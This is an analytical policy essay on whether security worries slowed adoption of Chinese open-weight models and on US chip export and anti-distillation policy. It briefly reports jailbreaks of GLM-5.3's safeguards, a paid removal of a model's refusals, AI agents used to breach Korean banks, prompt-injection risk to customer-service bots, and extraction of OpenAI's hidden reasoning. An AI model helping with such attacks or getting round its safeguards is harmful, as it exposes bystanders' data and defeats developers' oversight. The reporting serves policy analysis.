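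CAISI's sixth report, on 17 September 2026, evaluated the cyber skills of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, and found it the most capable open-weight model in that field. Anthropic then ran its own tests, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Fasano and colleagues add that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release when its Mythos Preview first showed it five months earlier.

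## Did security concerns keep people from using DeepSeek's models?

Governments began banning DeepSeek eight months before CAISI published its first evaluation. But bans don't test the trust claim, which is about what customers do when they are free to choose. Known security flaws did little to slow the spread of Chinese models among those customers. Companies did seem to care about one risk, that their data would end up in China, and they dealt with it by running the models themselves.

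### The bans

The first bans came within about two weeks of R1's release, and most were over concerns about user data. DeepSeek's app and website send what users type to servers in China. In April 2025 a House committee called them a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop.

| Government | Date in 2025 | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
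| Texas | 31 January | No DeepSeek on state-issued devices |
| Taiwan | 31 January | No use by government agencies |
| Australia | 4 February | Federal agencies had to remove DeepSeek from their systems and devices |
| New York | 10 February | No DeepSeek on state devices and networks |
| Virginia | 11 February | No DeepSeek on state devices and networks |
| South Korea | February | Several ministries blocked it on work computers, and the privacy regulator suspended new downloads from 15 February to 28 April |

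Italy's data protection authority acted after DeepSeek told it that European data protection law didn't apply to the company. South Korea's regulator let people who already had the app keep using it, and DeepSeek returned to the Korean app stores after revising its privacy policy. Other American states followed Texas. The US Navy had told its personnel in January to avoid DeepSeek at work and at home.

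Congress acted more slowly. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in February 2025, would have banned DeepSeek on devices at every federal agency. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have barred agencies from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Neither became law that year, but the annual defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, and barred contractors from using it in defence work. In November 2026 two House committee chairmen were still asking for a ban across federal systems and contract work, so Congress had evidently not passed a general ban by then.

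In September 2026 Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of using models from adversary countries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took the bill as a sign of American anxiety. In November the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes this as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. Neither measure would ban companies from using the models.

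Most of these measures stop officials from entering government information into a Chinese company's app. Apart from the defence act, they hardly affect businesses that run R1's weights in their own data centres. They also aren't evidence of what people prefer, since a civil servant in Texas has no choice. Some private firms may have followed the government's example, but any such effect is hard to see in the usage figures.

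### Downloads kept rising

In September 2025, NIST published CAISI's security warnings about DeepSeek's models and reported that downloads of the models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. By then the press had been reporting on R1's weak safeguards and DeepSeek's exposed database for eight months. The rise in downloads is evidence against the trust claim.

The growth since January that NIST reported is weaker evidence than it looks, because it started from a very low base, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. NIST's announcement also doesn't make clear whether the figure compares monthly rates or running totals, which can only go up. The same announcement listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged behind American models.

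CAISI supplied a more useful comparison that December, when it looked at Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a month after release. People had downloaded it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, only 10% as often as R1 in R1's first month, and less than 5% as often as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in its first month. These two ratios also allow a comparison that CAISI didn't draw:

R1's first month = 10 × Kimi's

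gpt-oss's first month = more than 20 × Kimi's

Gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the most famous Chinese model so far. A supporter of the trust claim could point out that gpt-oss was also more secure. But there are simpler explanations, because gpt-oss came from the company behind ChatGPT and one version was small enough to run on a good laptop. Fame seems to matter a lot, since Kimi beat R1 on all eight of CAISI's capability benchmarks but had far fewer downloads.

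Chinese models as a group were very popular in 2026. They made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the year to November, according to the House committees' report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Chinese models were also the three most popular in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had reached a similar conclusion, and The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that it attributed the success to lower cost. The firms it names are Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek had opened the market, but by 2026 it had several Chinese rivals there.

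AP (2026) called AI China's "hot new product in the United States" on 26 July, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3. By the autumn, think tanks were treating Chinese leadership in open-weight models as an established fact. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* called Chinese laboratories "the global default".

### What the figures leave out

Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A student may download a model and never run it, automated software may download the same one every night, and a company may download it once and use it for years. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a Chinese model, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a single download could support all of them. The counts also leave out people who use DeepSeek's app or pay DeepSeek or a cloud company to run the model.

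OpenRouter counts tokens, which comes closer to measuring use. But its customers are developers who came to a marketplace to compare models, and they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Its figures don't include a bank's direct contract with OpenAI or Airbnb's use of Alibaba's model on rented servers. One developer running agents overnight may also use more tokens than thousands of people asking a chatbot simple questions.

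Spending is an even worse measure, because a company that downloads the weights pays the developer nothing. All three measures support the claim that Chinese models are popular among developers who want open or cheap ones. They don't show that most American companies have chosen Chinese AI, or how many decided against it after looking at the security findings.

### What the House committees found

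The best evidence on people's reasons comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, led by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. It began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that a remark by Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had caught the committees' attention. He said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen models, within weeks of Commerce Secretary Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

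In July the committees added DoorDash, the food delivery company, to their inquiry. In their letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they conceded that American companies might choose Chinese models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization". Chinese experts told Global Times that the inquiry was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The staff also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, researchers and AI developers.

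The committees published their findings on 20 November 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main details of each case:

| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant for guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | The foundation of Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model |
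| DoorDash | 25 model families that it had approved and deployed | Various, including one model embedded in a larger system |

DoorDash counted a model family once it had spent $5,000 running it, so its 25 families could represent as little as $125,000 in spending, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

One of the report's five findings is that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy and that much of their use is hard to trace. Another is that companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best models, and that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative". According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed. Remarkably, two critics of Chinese AI are conceding that companies have sensible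 reasons of their own for using these models.

The committees also say that much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models, and that American firms sell Chinese laboratories labelled training data, a trade worth about $500 million a year according to a Forbes report they cite. They say Beijing deliberately uses free weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. They warn that the models are becoming more dangerous. Someone spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

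### Is it Huawei again?

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the models to the telecoms equipment that small American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. In the joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that AI models are harder to remove than radios, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

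The comparison with Huawei is useful as a warning that low prices can lead buyers to ignore official security advice. It is weaker on the difficulty of switching. DoorDash said that replacing its embedded model could take up to six months but that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. A company can also keep running weights it has already downloaded whatever Beijing decides, so losing access would only mean missing the next version. Hidden uses are a harder problem, because companies can't replace models they don't know they are using.

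The trust claim assumes that buyers know what they are buying, and in software they often don't. Cursor is the best example. Its maker, Anysphere, sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, only when an independent developer discovered this. Until then, distrust of Chinese models couldn't have affected customers' decisions, because they didn't know they were using one. A disclosure rule like the one the administration was considering would give the claim a much fairer test than it has had, because customers of the same product could react to learning where its model came from.

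### The Korean bank breaches

The chairmen's "early warning" came from South Korea, where hackers broke into several of the largest banks in late September and early October 2026. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) called these the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 6 October the attacks had exposed the incomes, borrowing histories and other data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. A week later the count was 16 firms and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

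The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that searches computer systems for weaknesses by itself. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX ran with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that all of this took place in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money. South Korean police were still trying to establish whether the attacker was one person or a group.

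DeepSeek's model was one of several tools the hackers used, and American products helped them as well. More important for the trust claim, the banks' own use of DeepSeek did not cause the hacks, so they would have been just as exposed if every bank in the country had banned it. A Korean regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms it reviewed, which was a problem with the firms' own defences. Here a weak safeguard in an open-weight model harms people who never chose that model, even if they choose their own models carefully.

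What customers did next is better evidence that people care about security. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*:

675.5 − 655.4 = 20.1 trillion won, or about 3%

Money moves in and out of such accounts for many reasons, so the breaches may not explain the whole decline. But fixed-term deposits also fell, after five months of growth. Bank customers had just read that strangers might have their personal data, and they could move their money elsewhere. A developer choosing a model to summarise support calls faces no threat that immediate.

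### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly published a warning about distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to the agencies, the companies got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

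The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They say DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after R1, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but models released after R1 can't have been used to train the original version, which alarmed Washington in January 2025.

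The advisory's three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies and don't address whether to use DeepSeek. The recommendations are to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. The last of these could work against the trust claim. An honest customer whose heavy use looked like distillation would get worse answers without knowing it, and a company that wanted predictable results might then prefer a model it could run itself.

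The advisory is much more relevant to the security claim. If distillation helps make Chinese models cheap and nearly as good as American ones, blocking it should make them less attractive to buyers, whatever those buyers think about security.

### Refusing the app, running the weights

Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this arrangement makes customers' data much less likely to end up in China. The companies therefore seem willing to use a Chinese model's weights, but not necessarily to send their customers' messages to its developer in China.

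The Chinese military has made a similar choice. The committees found a People's Liberation Army project that called for running models from four Chinese companies on a network isolated from the internet. A July 2026 tender for an army cyber training centre also required DeepSeek. The chairmen note that large American companies use some of the same model families. The army's interest in the models suggests that it thinks they are good, but doesn't make the weights any more of a spying tool.

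Hosting a model domestically resolves the concern behind nearly all the bans of early 2025. It doesn't prevent the agent hijacking that CAISI found, which occurred with weights that CAISI had downloaded and run itself. Airbnb's assistant, for example, reads messages from strangers, and those messages could contain hidden instructions. The potential harm depends on the assistant's permissions. A bot that can only answer questions is a much smaller risk than one that can issue refunds. Domestic hosting also doesn't remove the politically triggered weaknesses that CrowdStrike found in code written by R1.

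The evidence supports only a narrow version of the trust claim. Companies care where their data goes, and an American server is enough to satisfy them. There is very little sign that they would pay more for a model that is harder to hijack, and no sign that they would pay more for one that refuses to help criminals. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, as saying more bluntly that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

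### Does trust matter more to governments and banks?

A supporter of the trust claim can reply that defence ministries, banks, hospitals and power companies are a better test of it than developers. These buyers have more to lose, often answer to regulators, and sign large, long contracts. American companies might still win them by being trustworthy, even if every start-up in San Francisco used Qwen. The bans fit this argument, since governments in Washington, Canberra and Taipei rejected DeepSeek for their own use.

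The House investigation can't settle whether security concerns kept people from using the models, because it examined a rental platform, a delivery service and a coding company, but no bank or hospital. But the committees' proposals give some reason to doubt that these concerns were enough. The report's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If cautious buyers were already avoiding the models, there would be less need to forbid them. A ban could still be sensible, since one careless electricity company can do a lot of damage, but then regulation rather than the market would be keeping the models out.

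Regulated industries also have a reason to prefer open-weight models because, as Ball noted, some aren't allowed to send their data to an outside company. For these buyers, distrust of outside suppliers favors open models, and most of the capable ones are Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority.

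The committees similarly ask for a national effort to build American open-weight models, with access to federal computing power and federal agencies as early customers, which they think would raise private companies' confidence in the products. They also propose systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Their other recommendations cover sharing information on threats, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies.

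American open-weight models already existed by then, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines. Their developers could advertise them as American and perhaps as more secure, but that had not been enough to win the market from cheaper Chinese models. The chairmen seemed to recognize this when they asked first for lower prices and better performance.

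## Which reading shaped controls on chips and on copying American models?

If American buyers wouldn't give up Chinese models over security, Washington could still try to make those models harder to build by limiting Chinese companies' access to chips and stopping them from copying American models. Dario Amodei and David Sacks agreed that R1 showed Chinese models were only months behind American ones. Amodei concluded that the United States should sell China fewer chips, while Sacks came to argue for selling more, first to other countries and then to China.

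Between April 2025 and November 2026 the Trump administration made five main decisions on chips and changed direction twice:

| Date | Decision | China's access | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | The chips might end up in a supercomputer |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser, indirectly | The rule held back American technology abroad |
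| July 2025 | Return of H20 sales | Looser | Taking sales from Huawei |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to approved buyers | Looser | Strengthening national security |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter | Closing a way round the existing controls |

None of these reasons mentions DeepSeek. Members of Congress who wanted tighter controls cited it repeatedly.

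### The H20 licence requirement

On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked Trump's national security adviser to consider controlling the H20. The request could be considered in the review of export controls that Trump had ordered on his first day in office. The two lawmakers argued that DeepSeek's use of the H800 showed that Washington had to update its controls more often, and they rejected the idea that R1 had discredited them. They also wrote that DeepSeek had made "extensive use" of the H20, which is less certain, since DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s. In February, senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley made the same request.

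Officials had been thinking about restricting the H20 since the Biden administration, according to GDN Online's *Trump and Nvidia CEO discuss DeepSeek, AI chip exports during meeting*. Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 31 January, in a meeting arranged before the uproar over DeepSeek. R1 may have made the H20 restriction more urgent.

R1 also increased demand for Nvidia's H20 chip. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's cheap models. Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, partly to build up stocks before a ban. A drawback of debating a control in public for months is that it gives the other side time to buy.

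Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 9 April, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House had shelved the restriction. Huang had just attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that cost $1 million a head, and one of their sources linked the reversal to Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres. But Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States. If lobbying won Nvidia a reprieve, it was very short, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold chips and cancelled commitments.

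The government told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that the United States had restricted since 2022. The H20 computes slowly but exchanges data quickly with other chips, so a large group of them can still be powerful. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued at the time that Tencent had probably broken the supercomputer rule already, and that the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 was "also likely in breach". In its statement, the Commerce Department cited only the president's directive to protect "our national and economic security".

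R1 is more likely to have influenced this decision than any of the other four. Less than three months after R1, the government restricted the chip that Amodei and other supporters of the controls had asked it to restrict, against the wishes of the company that made it. But officials didn't cite DeepSeek, and Feng and Allyn's sources had expected the restriction as part of Trump's trade war with China. R1 probably brought the decision forward, but the government might well have made it anyway.

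### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

On 16 April, the day after Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement, the House Select Committee on China published its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The government had imposed the requirement a week earlier, so the report can't have caused it. But the report was the fullest official case against DeepSeek, and Moolenaar kept citing it when the administration changed course.

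The committee's main findings were that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China, that its chatbot distorts answers to suit the Communist Party, that DeepSeek probably copied American models, and that it runs on restricted American chips.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek stores user data in China, because its own privacy policy says so. The House Select Committee on China also cited researchers at Feroot Security, who found code on DeepSeek's login page linking it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon classes as a Chinese military company. But the committee admitted that the extent of any data transmission through China Mobile "remains unconfirmed", which is hard to reconcile with its summary, which states flatly that DeepSeek "funnels" data through connected infrastructure.

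The House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The committee's announcement of the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped the limit to sensitive topics and gave the figure as more than 85% of "DeepSeek's responses". The figure came from the company Promptfoo and seems to rest on a set of 1,156 questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high later refused about 83% of the same set. If so, the 85% doesn't measure Chinese censorship alone, although R1 does censor heavily.

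For the chips, the committee relied on an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to 60,000 from Nvidia. Whether that number suggests lawbreaking depends on when Nvidia could sell each kind to China:

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Without a licence until April 2025 |
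| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

Of the 60,000 chips, 50,000 were of kinds that Nvidia had been free to sell. The committee was right that the United States now restricted all of them, but only the H100s would be evidence of smuggling, and the number of H100s is an outside estimate. Singapore had charged three people in a case that the committee linked to DeepSeek, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had illegally obtained chips there.

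The committee's recommendations closely fit the security claim. It wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, and it wanted BIS to control the H20 and Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. It also proposed rewards for people who report smuggling, and devices that reveal a chip's location. Finally, it recommended banning federal purchases of Chinese AI and monitoring China's progress towards human-level AI more closely.

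The committee recommended that a federal agency, possibly the AI Safety Institute or the National Security Agency, write physical and cybersecurity standards to help American developers protect the most advanced models from copying and theft. Aschenbrenner and Sullivan had asked for much the same in 2024. The committee didn't propose making the standards compulsory, and they covered theft rather than the harm a model might do. Two politicians who regarded DeepSeek as a profound threat had therefore accepted the security claim without asking for new safety testing.

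### Why Sacks wanted to sell more chips

The administration next loosened controls. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued late in Biden's term, would have capped most countries' purchases of American chips. It would have exempted 18 close allies, according to CSET. On 9 May 2025, Sacks wrote, "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go" (Klimasinska, 2025, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*). On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department told BIS not to enforce it.

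Sacks, who was in Riyadh with Trump that day, told an investment forum that the rule "literally restricted the diffusion" of American technology around the world, according to Reuters. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025). These arguments are about allies and customers rather than DeepSeek. Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied against the rule, foreign governments disliked it, and Trump was touring Gulf states that wanted chips. Any of these explains the timing better than a DeepSeek model released four months earlier.

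DeepSeek affected how Sacks talked about the race. Before DeepSeek, he said, people thought Chinese models were years behind, "and we realized that they are only months behind". Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reports that he blamed strict controls on American hardware for helping Huawei. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reports that when he again put the gap at three to six months, the White House explained that he meant models such as DeepSeek's and that Chinese chips were still years behind.

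If Chinese models are close and Chinese chips are far behind, the United States has only chips left to bargain with or withhold. Amodei wanted to deny them to China because he cared about which country would have the strongest models in the next few years. Sacks's goal was market share, so he wanted the world to depend on American hardware before Huawei could offer an alternative.

Sacks's argument, unlike Amodei's, is weaker the further behind Huawei is, because the United States then has less need to sell chips to keep Huawei from winning customers. Moolenaar made this point to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2025, after the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. In his letter (House Select Committee on China, 2025), he cited Kessler's estimate that Huawei would make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. By the committee's earlier figures, Nvidia had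 made more than a million chips for the Chinese market since March 2024. Huawei couldn't have replaced those, so most H20s would have added to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

Sacks replied to critics that the United States could "deprive Huawei" of market share without selling "the latest and greatest chips" (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025), but that description leaves out how well it runs finished models. His strongest point is that every Chinese company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips is a customer Huawei has to win over later. The strength of that point, like that of Nvidia's own argument about Huawei, depends on how soon the decisive AI systems arrive.

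Lobbying is a good rival explanation for the July reversal. Nvidia had pressed the administration hard for access to China, and critics in the Senate later linked that lobbying to the reversal. Trade is another, since Washington and Beijing were still negotiating tariffs that summer. Sacks gave officials an argument for why selling might be wise, but they also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to DeepSeek or Huawei.

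### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

Sacks had said that the United States shouldn't sell China its best chips. By November 2025 officials were discussing selling it the H200, which was much more powerful than the H20. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025), Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers", would decide himself, and understood Xi Jinping best. Those remarks suggest that diplomacy was a major consideration. A letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) released on 3 December warned against the sale and noted that H20 exports had resumed after Nvidia lobbied for them.

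Five days later Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States (Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)). In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption that it would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out, include these:

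- The buyer must screen its customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

These conditions are mostly about who uses the chips. They would do little to stop an approved company from training a strong commercial model, which was Amodei's worry.

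BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives the policy's purpose as "to strengthen national security". Eight months earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted a weaker chip in the name of national security. Officials on both sides had learned to make the security claim, so the wording is little evidence of whether they believed it. The 25% payment is better evidence. It doesn't reduce the harm if selling the chips helps China's military or its AI companies, and if selling them weakens Huawei, a charge on each sale undercuts that by making Nvidia's chips a worse deal. The payment makes most sense as a way to raise money or to make the sale easier to defend at home.

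Moolenaar used DeepSeek as an argument again that month in a letter to Lutnick. He wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support as an ordinary commercial partner before evidence emerged connecting DeepSeek to the Chinese military (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which Chinese customers are harmless. The licensing policy stayed in place.

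BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to government records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

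In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was also restricting imports. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licences that the Chinese authorities granted one by one (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington would reportedly let each company buy up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, China was turning to domestic chips.

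Nvidia's sales then rose briefly. In its third quarter it sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Amodei's valuation of DeepSeek's chips works out at about $20,000 each, which gives a rough idea of the number:

$2.4 billion ÷ $20,000 = 120,000 chips

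That is about a seventh of the number BIS had approved by May. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them and expected to sell none in the next quarter.

This outcome is awkward for Sacks, because his plan depended on Chinese companies becoming attached to American chips and Beijing didn't intend to let that happen. It also means that the H200 decision did less damage to the American lead than its critics feared, at least within China's borders. But China limited that damage, and a policy based on the security claim wouldn't have left that choice to Beijing.

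### Renting chips abroad

By 2026 a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) said that chips meant for a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they were shipped, but it didn't clearly cover chips that such a company rented from another owner.

In November BIS dealt with renting directly. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation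 and added up over all the chips. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which compute as fast as H100s, so the same cluster in a rented data centre would be about 2.7 times the limit. A company can't easily avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

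*DeepSeek Unmasked* had recommended controls on remote access 19 months earlier, and the House had passed a bill to allow them. But the immediate cause of the rule seems to have been a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

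Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". The Commerce Department replied that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. If Trump was right, his Commerce Secretary had put the trade truce ahead of enforcing the chip controls. The remark is unusually direct evidence that trade sometimes took priority over security. It didn't always, since the administration issued the new rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

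The November rule tightened BIS's chip controls but also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including a category that Biden's officials had created to control exports of the most advanced models' weights.

### Copying American models

A company needs access to an American model's answers to distil it, and chip controls do not block that access. *DeepSeek Unmasked* called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled models from OpenAI and others. According to the committee, DeepSeek's staff used aliases, dozens of accounts and foreign banking channels to hide who they were.

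OpenAI gave the committee the most specific evidence. It wrote in a letter that DeepSeek's employees had bypassed OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, which it normally hides, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. It also found phrases and reasoning patterns in R1 that resembled those of its own models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models, so if the account is accurate, DeepSeek broke a contract. The committee didn't publish the underlying logs, and OpenAI was accusing a rival that had just embarrassed it.

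Even if the accusation of copying is true, it may not explain R1's results. DeepSeek had published its method, and American researchers soon reproduced some of those results. Copied answers could still have saved DeepSeek time and money, especially in preparing data. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed what DeepSeek took from American models, including legal work, question answering, several kinds of writing and the ability to act as an agent. The list is consistent with this explanation because it omits mathematics, the subject in which R1 matched o1, although the agencies say elsewhere that DeepSeek targeted reasoning in general.

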